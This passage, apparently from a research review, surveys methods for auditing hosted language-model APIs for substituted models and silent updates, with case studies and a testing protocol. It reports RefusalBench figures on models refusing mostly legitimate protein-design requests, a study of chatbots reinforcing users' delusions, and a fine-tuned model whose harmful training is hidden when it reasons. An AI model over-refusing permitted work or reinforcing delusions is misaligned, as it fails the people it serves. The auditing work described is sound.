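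Even if a host runs the same model as the trusted copy, the distance between their samples won't be exactly zero, because samples vary. To measure this variation, the tester repeatedly draws pairs of samples from the trusted copy and records the distance between them. The test flags the host if its distance from the trusted copy is larger than 99% of these distances, which gives a 1% risk of a false alarm.

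In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it usually detected changes such as quantization or a hidden watermark. But in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the test's power to detect quantization in smaller models stayed below 20%. Simpler methods did even worse. Classifiers trained to tell quantized models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and asking models about their size or precision gave reliable answers in under 5% of cases.

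In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints for four Llama models. They accepted either full or 16-bit precision as genuine.

| Host | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 of 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 of 4 |
| Groq | 2 of 4 |
| Fireworks AI | 1 of 4 |
| Replicate | 1 of 2 |
| Anyscale, Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI | 0 of 13 |

Chance alone would explain very few of these 11 results. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no host saw the results before publication. The figures are more than two years old and may not describe any of these hosts today.

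Some of the differences were large. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, a completely different model. Perplexity's replies were less varied than the original's, which could happen if a host ignored the requested temperature, so the difference doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model.

The distance is also only moderately related to accuracy. On programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found pairs of endpoints that were both right less than 10% of the time but gave very different replies. For example, Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B wrote incorrect code, while a heavily quantized copy wrote nonsense. Both failures count the same in an accuracy score, but a customer would notice the nonsense much sooner.

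### Telling honest settings from a substitute model

Gao and colleagues' test needs several replies to each prompt, so a dishonest host might recognise the repeated prompts and answer them with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt and can use ordinary customer requests as prompts.

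For each prompt, the tester also generates about 100 replies with a trusted local copy of the model. The local copy scores every reply, including the host's, by how low the chosen tokens rank among the tokens it predicts. The tester then calculates the percentile of the host's score among the local scores. If the host runs the same model in the same way, each percentile is equally likely, so with 200 prompts about 20 of the host's replies should land in each tenth of the scale. If 50 land in the top tenth, the host is choosing low-ranked tokens more often than the genuine model would.

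In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, this test outperformed Gao and colleagues' test with the same number of paid requests. However, it requires the model's weights, so it can't check a closed model such as Claude. Gao and colleagues' test needs only samples of text, as *DiFR* (2025) notes. A tester could therefore use it to compare two endpoints for the same closed model.

Both tests compare the host with one reference setup, which makes it hard to tell cheating from an unusual but honest setting. *API-TAIL* (2026), an October preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. It starts from the idea that a changed setting shifts all of a host's replies a little, while an occasional substitute model produces individual replies that look very strange. For each reply, the tester calculates:

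z = (surprise of the reply − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability under the claimed model. A reply's z score is the number of standard deviations by which its total surprise exceeds the expected total. If the total is 66, the expected total is 45 and the standard deviation is 6, then z is 3.5. The tester first finds the temperature that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero, which corrects for most changes of settings, and then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the limit for this count, the tester runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate setups and counts such replies under each.

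The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. Under the same strict calibration, adapted versions of the two older tests never detected the main substitutes at that rate.

With ordinary user settings, the test detected an older Qwen model from one host 69% of the time but never detected the same model from the developer's own platform. The researchers simulated the substitution by mixing replies from different sources, and the company that invented the method adapted the rival tests itself. Nobody outside the hosts could confirm that the 26 "honest" endpoints ran the advertised model. The researchers also set aside ten endpoints that used four-bit weights, added their own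 instructions or ignored the requested temperature, so the false alarm rate doesn't apply to such hosts.

The developer's own endpoint appeared to apply a hidden presence penalty of about 1.5, which makes the model less likely to reuse a token that has already appeared. The endpoint passed the test only because the test counted setups with such penalties as legitimate. An assistant that has to copy the same amount into several rows might well behave differently with this penalty.

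### What a positive result proves

A positive result from Gao and colleagues' test or the rank-based test is good evidence that the host's replies differ from the reference, but it doesn't identify the cause. When vLLM dropped the marker from Kimi's prompts, either test would probably have flagged the server, although the weights were genuine. A positive result from *API-TAIL* is stronger evidence of a substitute model, but it could also come from a legitimate setting that the tester didn't include.

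These tests also can't show whether a host meant to deceive its customers. Cai and colleagues point out that a host might redirect requests to another version of a model because the first is overloaded. Customers should still be told, but this is different from secretly selling them a cheaper model.

A different distribution isn't necessarily a worse one. A host might add an instruction to report damaged files, which would change the replies and reduce silent failures. A host could also pass a test that uses ordinary prompts and still fail on unusual ones. These audits mostly used encyclopedia passages, conversations, code and mathematics, so they would miss a parser fault that affects only tool calls. The choice of prompts affected the results of Gao and colleagues' test, which flagged more endpoints with programming and instruction prompts than with encyclopedia passages.

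If a test finds a difference between two hosts, the spreadsheet company mainly has a reason not to reuse one host's failure rates for the other. To find out whether the difference matters, it would have to send the damaged files and their valid controls to both hosts.

### RefusalBench and the access path

Refusals are especially hard to attribute because a filter and a model can produce nearly identical text. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent each of 141 protein-design prompts five times to each of 19 models in May 2026. The prompts came in groups of three that described the same task for different proteins: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled microbe.

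| Model | Refused, harmless protein | Refused, most dangerous group | Refused overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

These prompts are mostly legitimate research requests, not invalid inputs, so a high refusal rate doesn't show whether a model would recognise a cut-off file. Even in the most dangerous group, the prompts have a research purpose, and experts could disagree about which ones a model should refuse. The study is relevant for its argument about where refusals come from.

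Weidener and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the access path, which includes any filters and instructions between the customer and the weights. After they accounted for task and risk level, the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, although the more cautious of their two intervals runs from about 6 to 78. The recorded reason for 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals was "safety policy". In a smaller test with four other system prompts, the two Claude models still refused every prompt about dangerous microbes and toxins, which looks more like a fixed filter than a model's response to each request.

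The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The study automatically recorded replies blocked by a content filter on Amazon's service as "safety policy" refusals, but that label could also cover a model's own decision to refuse. The two Opus versions also behaved very differently on harmless proteins, even though the researchers accessed both through Anthropic. Either the models themselves differ or a filter treats them differently, and the refusal rates aren't enough to tell which.

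Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the rest of the path. Doing so would require testing the same weights on different paths. Kimi K2.6's weights are public, so a tester could send the 141 prompts to several hosts and to a private server with no filters. If the refusal rate fell from 95% to 10% on the private server, the original host's filters or instructions would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 95% everywhere, the refusals would probably come from the weights.

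## Repeated tests over time and silent updates

A company that has chosen a model and a host can't assume its test results will last. An endpoint that rejected most of the cut-off spreadsheets in January might total them without a warning in June. The company would then need to know whether something had changed at the host or the two tests differed for another reason.

Whether repeated tests reach the same model depends partly on the name they use. A pinned version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is meant to always refer to the same model. An alias, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, may be switched to newer models by the host. Both can be affected by silent updates, which are unannounced changes to the model or its serving software. Even if the host never changes a pinned model's weights, it can still change the software that runs the model.

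### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Researchers were repeating tests of commercial AI services before large language models were widely used. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested such services in 2022 and found significant shifts in a third of them, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

The same three researchers, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), later compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 did much better in June than in March. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

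Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the study had mistaken changes in behaviour for lost ability. One of their objections was that the original prime-number test used only primes. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, though neither can tell primes from composites. The figures of 84% and 51% cover both kinds of number. If half the numbers are composite, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so GPT-4's June result is about what it would have got without doing any mathematics.

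Their other objection concerned format. The June version tended to put formatting marks around its code, which prevent even correct code from running. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the customer's application. The marks would break an application that runs the model's reply directly but make no difference to one that removes them first.

Neither objection rules out a real change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that Chen, Zaharia and Zou also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when they repeated a question, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Variation of that size could not produce a fall of 33 points.

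However, the study is weak evidence of silent updates. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) says the fall in working code happened "without any version change", but the study compared two explicitly different versions, as Chauvin and colleagues note. It shows what can happen when a customer moves from one version to the next, whether by choice or because an alias now points to the new one.

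### Variation on a single day

Two tests on different dates will nearly always give slightly different results. To tell whether the date matters, a tester has to know how much results differ between tests on the same date. *ChatLog* (2023), another early study of ChatGPT, allowed for this by sending the same 1,000 questions three times each day.

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) shows how easily researchers can go wrong without such repeats. The researchers had a hosted model rank items, then resent 100 of the requests, byte for byte, at least 24 hours later. Only 78 of the 100 rankings were identical. The researchers called this effect "overnight drift", and it occurred with no change in the metadata that the host returned with its replies.

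The researchers then sent the same requests five times on each of two days and compared the replies within and between days. The median rate of full agreement was 80.5% on the same day and 80.0% across days. The rankings varied even within a day, probably because of how the host batched requests. The overnight gap was not the cause, so the researchers withdrew their first explanation. Most of the changes were also minor, since the top-ranked item stayed the same in 95 of the 100 original pairs.

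A same-day comparison helps only if the test conditions are the same on both days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that chatbots' scores for presidents' actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. But both runs on a given day used identical prompts, while the order of the items changed between days, which could account for some or all of the extra difference.

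The testers' own software can also change between test dates. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment and got a different result. A same-day comparison of two configurations linked the difference to a group of six changes in the testers' own set-up, and the paper does not claim that the host changed anything.

### Claude Sonnet 4.6 between June and August 2026

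Anthropic states in its documentation that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". But it says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the software that selects tokens can change, which can cause "minor differences".

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found larger differences. The main study asked models about moral dilemmas in several equivalent forms, such as whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. In August, Huang put some of the June questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 again, under the same model name, for a comparison of 768 trials.

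| Measure | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning at the "low" setting | 279 characters | None |
| Effect of the order in which the answers appeared | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Effect of asking "approve" or "oppose" | −0.273 | −0.273 |

The model also began to refuse to answer two dilemmas about vets that it had previously answered. Anyone comparing failure rates would have recorded more refusals in August, although the model's name had not changed and its weights may not have either.

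Chance is unlikely to explain all of these changes. When Huang sent identical prompts to Claude models two to four weeks apart, 97.5% to 98.8% of the answers agreed. The fall in the order effect was measured on only 11 matched groups of questions, so its size is uncertain, but two larger comparisons showed similar falls of 41% to 48%.

The software that sent the questions is a more serious alternative explanation. Huang used a command-line program that adds its own text to every request. The fixed part of this text was the same in both months, but the date and the program's version number changed. These differences seem unlikely to have stopped the model from reasoning. A new version of the program could in principle have passed on the "low" setting differently, but that would not explain the change in the order effect, which Huang measured with reasoning switched off.

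A change in Anthropic's serving software therefore seems the most likely cause, but Huang doesn't claim to have identified it. The paper calls the result "behavioral drift under an unchanged recorded model identifier", which is about as much as an outsider could know. A tester who had tracked only the stable measure in the last row of the table would have concluded that nothing had happened.

### A GPT-4o result that disappeared and came back

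The next case is much weaker, though it looks more dramatic. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used GPT-4o as a judge. An agent chose at random among 11 ways of prompting another model, and GPT-4o compared the reply with one from a standard prompt. The software then made the chosen prompt more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Liu measured how much the preferences learned on one type of task affected those learned on another, with zero meaning no effect.

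In May 2026, the average over eight runs was 1.18, with individual runs between 0.74 and 1.74. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same pinned version of GPT-4o and got exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

The eight exact zeros in a row suggest instead that the preferences never moved from their starting point. The agent's choices were random, so a judge with new preferences, or with none, should still have produced slightly different results in each run. The preferences could have stayed fixed if the judge's replies were errors or unreadable text and the software skipped the update each time. In a separate check, GPT-4o's results also included an accuracy of zero, which Liu excluded as a data artefact.

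Both batches had gone through api2d, a proxy that passes requests on to OpenAI. On 27 June, Liu ran the experiment through a different service, DMXAPI, and the effect returned, at 0.99. It also appeared in all ten runs of a further comparison. If OpenAI updated the model, it must have either reversed the update within weeks or applied it to only one route. A fault at the proxy or in Liu's software would explain the results more simply.

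The paper is also inconsistent about what the second route was. It lists the DMXAPI run as a completed test of the official API, but elsewhere states that Liu did not attempt one. The raw replies from June would probably settle the matter. If they contain error messages, the apparent change in the model was an ordinary failure.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence of a change. It stud
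ies how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations. Graders counted harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

The team tested gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with mid-August results for the same model name from SpiralBench, a public benchmark. They used only the 14 opening prompts that both tests shared, and GPT-5 graded both sets of responses. The model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, and roughly the reverse in October.

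A change in the ChatGPT-5 endpoint is the most likely explanation for this reversal, even with only 14 conversations. A change in the simulated user, the grading or the test software would probably have affected GPT-4o too, but GPT-4o's results were roughly the same on both dates.

The comparison doesn't establish whether the update was silent or OpenAI announced it. As Kaplan points out, gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias, so OpenAI was free to point it to a newer model. Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they write that the version had remained the same and that safety benchmarks are "practically for naught", but their results do show that a two-month-old test of an alias can be badly out of date.

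### Log probability tracking

None of these researchers could say on which day the change happened, because they tested on only a few dates. Running a full benchmark every few hours would help date such a change, but it gets expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day for about $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days.

Chauvin and colleagues devised a much cheaper method called log probability tracking. They send the endpoint the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A change to a model's weights usually affects its response to every prompt, so even a meaningless prompt can reveal the change.

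The log probabilities vary a little from one request to the next, partly because of batching. The method therefore averages them for each token over many requests and compares the averages from two periods:

S = the average, over all tokens, of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

If a token is missing from one reply's list, it gets the lowest value on that list. Here is an invented example with three tokens:

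| Possible first token | Before | Next day, no change | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.70 | −0.72 | −1.90 |
| "It" | −1.30 | −1.27 | −0.40 |
| "X" | −2.50 | −2.51 | −3.70 |
| S, compared with "before" | | 0.02 | 1.10 |

To judge whether a value of S could be due to chance, the tester mixes the replies from both periods, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S. Repeating this many times shows how often random groups differ as much as the real ones.

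In laboratory tests on five small open models, the method detected much smaller changes than competing methods. It could reliably detect when about one in 1,000 of a model's weights had been removed, whereas model equality testing, which compares two sets of replies, needed about half to be removed. Sending the letter every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

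The team then queried 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the next 24, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Host | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking |
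|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Most of these rates are based on too little data to rank the providers. Azure's rate comes from two changes, and DeepSeek's from about a month of tracking one endpoint. OpenAI's result is stronger evidence, because its endpoints would have had about six changes at the average rate. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, even though anyone can download a copy of these models that won't change.

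Nobody outside the hosts could confirm the changes. When the researchers asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### B3IT: prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

Many hosts don't return log probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the reply, called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely next token.

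Such prompts are sensitive to small updates because a low temperature magnifies differences between token scores. A model gives each token a score, and the chance of choosing a token is proportional to e^(score/temperature). Suppose two tokens are tied, each with a 50% chance, and an update raises one score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the chance of choosing that token rises only to 50.5%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%. On an ordinary prompt, where one token is far ahead, the same update would have no visible effect.

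Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round numbers and batching adds small variations, so near ties are common in practice. The method has four steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero. Keep the prompts that produce more than one first token.
2. Choose five of these border inputs and send each one 50 times, to record how often each token normally appears.
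3. At every later check, send each of the five prompts three more times.
4. Measure how far the new shares of each token are from the recorded ones, and average this distance over the five prompts.

Three replies to one prompt would not be enough to show that a model had changed. If two tokens are equally likely, the chance that three replies all contain the same one is 2 × (½)³, or 25%. A tester who took a missing token as a sign of change would get a false alarm on a quarter of checks. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000.

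The distance in the last step is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares. For a prompt with two equally likely tokens, it is 0.17 if the three replies split two to one and 0.5 if they all agree. An unchanged model would therefore average about 0.25 over many checks. If an update makes the model strongly favour one of the two tokens on each of the five prompts, the average rises to about 0.5. It can reach 1 if the replies contain only tokens that had not appeared before.

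Chauvin and colleagues used the method to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They flagged an endpoint if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days, which filters out brief disturbances and chance variation. They flagged eight endpoints.

One of the eight flagged changes matched an entry in the public changelog of the host Together AI. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. This match is good evidence that the method works, but the change was not silent. Customers could have learned of it from the changelog, though not from the model name in their application's code. Two other flagged changes, both to a DeepSeek model at other hosts, may have been similar replacements.

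Eight changes in 23 days equals about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from log probability tracking. The two projects covered different endpoints and used different rules, so the higher rate doesn't show that hosts now make changes more often.

B3IT costs more than log probability tracking but is still cheap. Checking the monitored endpoints hourly would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, and finding the border inputs cost less than one cent per endpoint.

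### What the detectors miss

Log probability tracking works only where the host returns log probabilities. When its inventors tried 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosts, only 164 (23%) returned them. Hosts can also withdraw support. In September 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests to its GPT-4.1 models for fewer than 16 output tokens when they came through OpenRouter, though it still accepted them through its own interface.

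B3IT covers more endpoints but not all of them. Its inventors surveyed 131 endpoints and found at least one border input on 78%. Two endpoints on Amazon's service hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the model's first token. The researchers also left out expensive endpoints, so it is less clear how well the method would work on the most capable commercial models.

Both methods check only the start of a reply to a tiny prompt, so they would miss a broken output parser that damages only tool calls or a new filter that blocks customers' names. They can also easily miss a fault that affects few requests. If a host sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, as Anthropic did at first in August 2025, the chance that any of 24 hourly checks goes to a wrong server is only about 18%, and the average would barely change. As with model equality testing, a dishonest host could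 also treat the checks differently from other requests.

Besides giving false reassurance, tests can detect changes that don't matter to customers. On one Chutes endpoint, log probability tracking flagged a change in the text of the tokens, though their probabilities were the same. The researchers think the host had made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. New graphics processors could also shift the probabilities slightly without affecting how the model handles a damaged file.

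An alarm from either detector means only that the old failure rates may no longer apply. Neither detector measures failures, so the spreadsheet company can't tell from an alarm whether its assistant now misses more cut-off files, fewer or the same number.

### A protocol for comparison over time

To find out whether failure behaviour has changed, the company has to repeat the failure test itself. Most of the mistaken or doubtful conclusions above arose because something besides the model had also changed between the two dates, so the main task is to keep everything except the model the same.

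The inputs should be identical byte for byte in every run, including the standing instructions, the list of tools and the order of the files. Testers should check the requests their computer sends, because client software may add dates or version numbers. The test set should also include valid inputs as controls.

The judge should stay the same too. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases largely cancel out if it applies them equally before and after. A hosted judge can change like any other hosted model, so the company should save all the replies from the first date and have the judge grade them again on the second date. If the judge found 42 silent failures in January and finds 55 in the same replies in June, it has become stricter, and the January count is no longer a fair baseline.

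Several runs on each date show how much the results vary without any update. Suppose the company sends 200 damaged files five times on each date and counts the silent failures:

| Date | Silent failures in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| January | 38, 44, 41, 47, 40 | 42 |
| June, first possibility | 45, 39, 48, 43, 45 | 44 |
| June, second possibility | 61, 58, 66, 63, 62 | 62 |

In the first case, the June runs overlap with the January ones, so the difference of two files isn't evidence of a change. In the second, every June run is worse than every January run. If the date made no difference, a separation this clean, in either direction, would occur about 0.8% of the time, in two of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. Spreading each set of five runs over two or three days would be better still, because one busy afternoon at the host could affect all five.

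A repeated test that finds no difference may have missed a real change. With 200 files per test, an observed rise of one percentage point is compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about nine. Kaplan therefore recommends reporting how large a change the test could have missed.

An open-weight model on the company's own computer is a useful control if the company also freezes the software that runs it. If silent failures rise from 42 to 62 at the hosted endpoint but only from 70 to 71 for the local model, the cause is probably at the host. If the local model's failures instead rise from 70 to 90, something in the test has changed. GPT-4o was a similar but less reliable control in the ChatGPT-5 comparison, because its host could have changed it too.

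Besides the usual logs and settings, testers should save the date and time of every run, the route the requests took, and both the model name they requested and the one the host returned. With these records, a series of error messages would be hard to mistake for a new model. If the requests go through a proxy, sending a few of them directly to the developer on the same day would show whether the proxy is causing the problem.

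Testers should compare a model's answers with reasoning on and off if the product might use both, because a change in the model may show at only one of the settings. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. With reasoning on, they were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. Testers should also record how much reasoning the model actually did, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped reasoning at a setting whose name had not changed.

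The company can run a cheap detector between full tests. If it flags a change, the company should look for an announcement from the host and repeat the full failure test, including the same-day runs and the local control. It should also repeat the test on a fixed schedule, perhaps every month or two, because the detectors miss some changes.

Announced updates also need a full test, because a newer version can perform worse than the one it replaces. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive releases from each of four families of open models on questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety. The average score moved by 8.0 points from one release to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse.

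Chishti and colleagues suggest setting a separate pass mark for each type of risk before switching versions, so that a better average can't hide a serious new fault. For example, a company might require all replies in a certain category to be valid JSON. Such a rule also needs repeated runs, as their own trial shows. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change at the host. But they had also seen identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so the failure could easily have been chance.

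Staying on a pinned version only postpones the switch, because hosts eventually retire old models. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that of four models its researchers had audited earlier, only gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name. The best time to compare an old version with its replacement is while both are available, because the company can send the same files to both on the same day.
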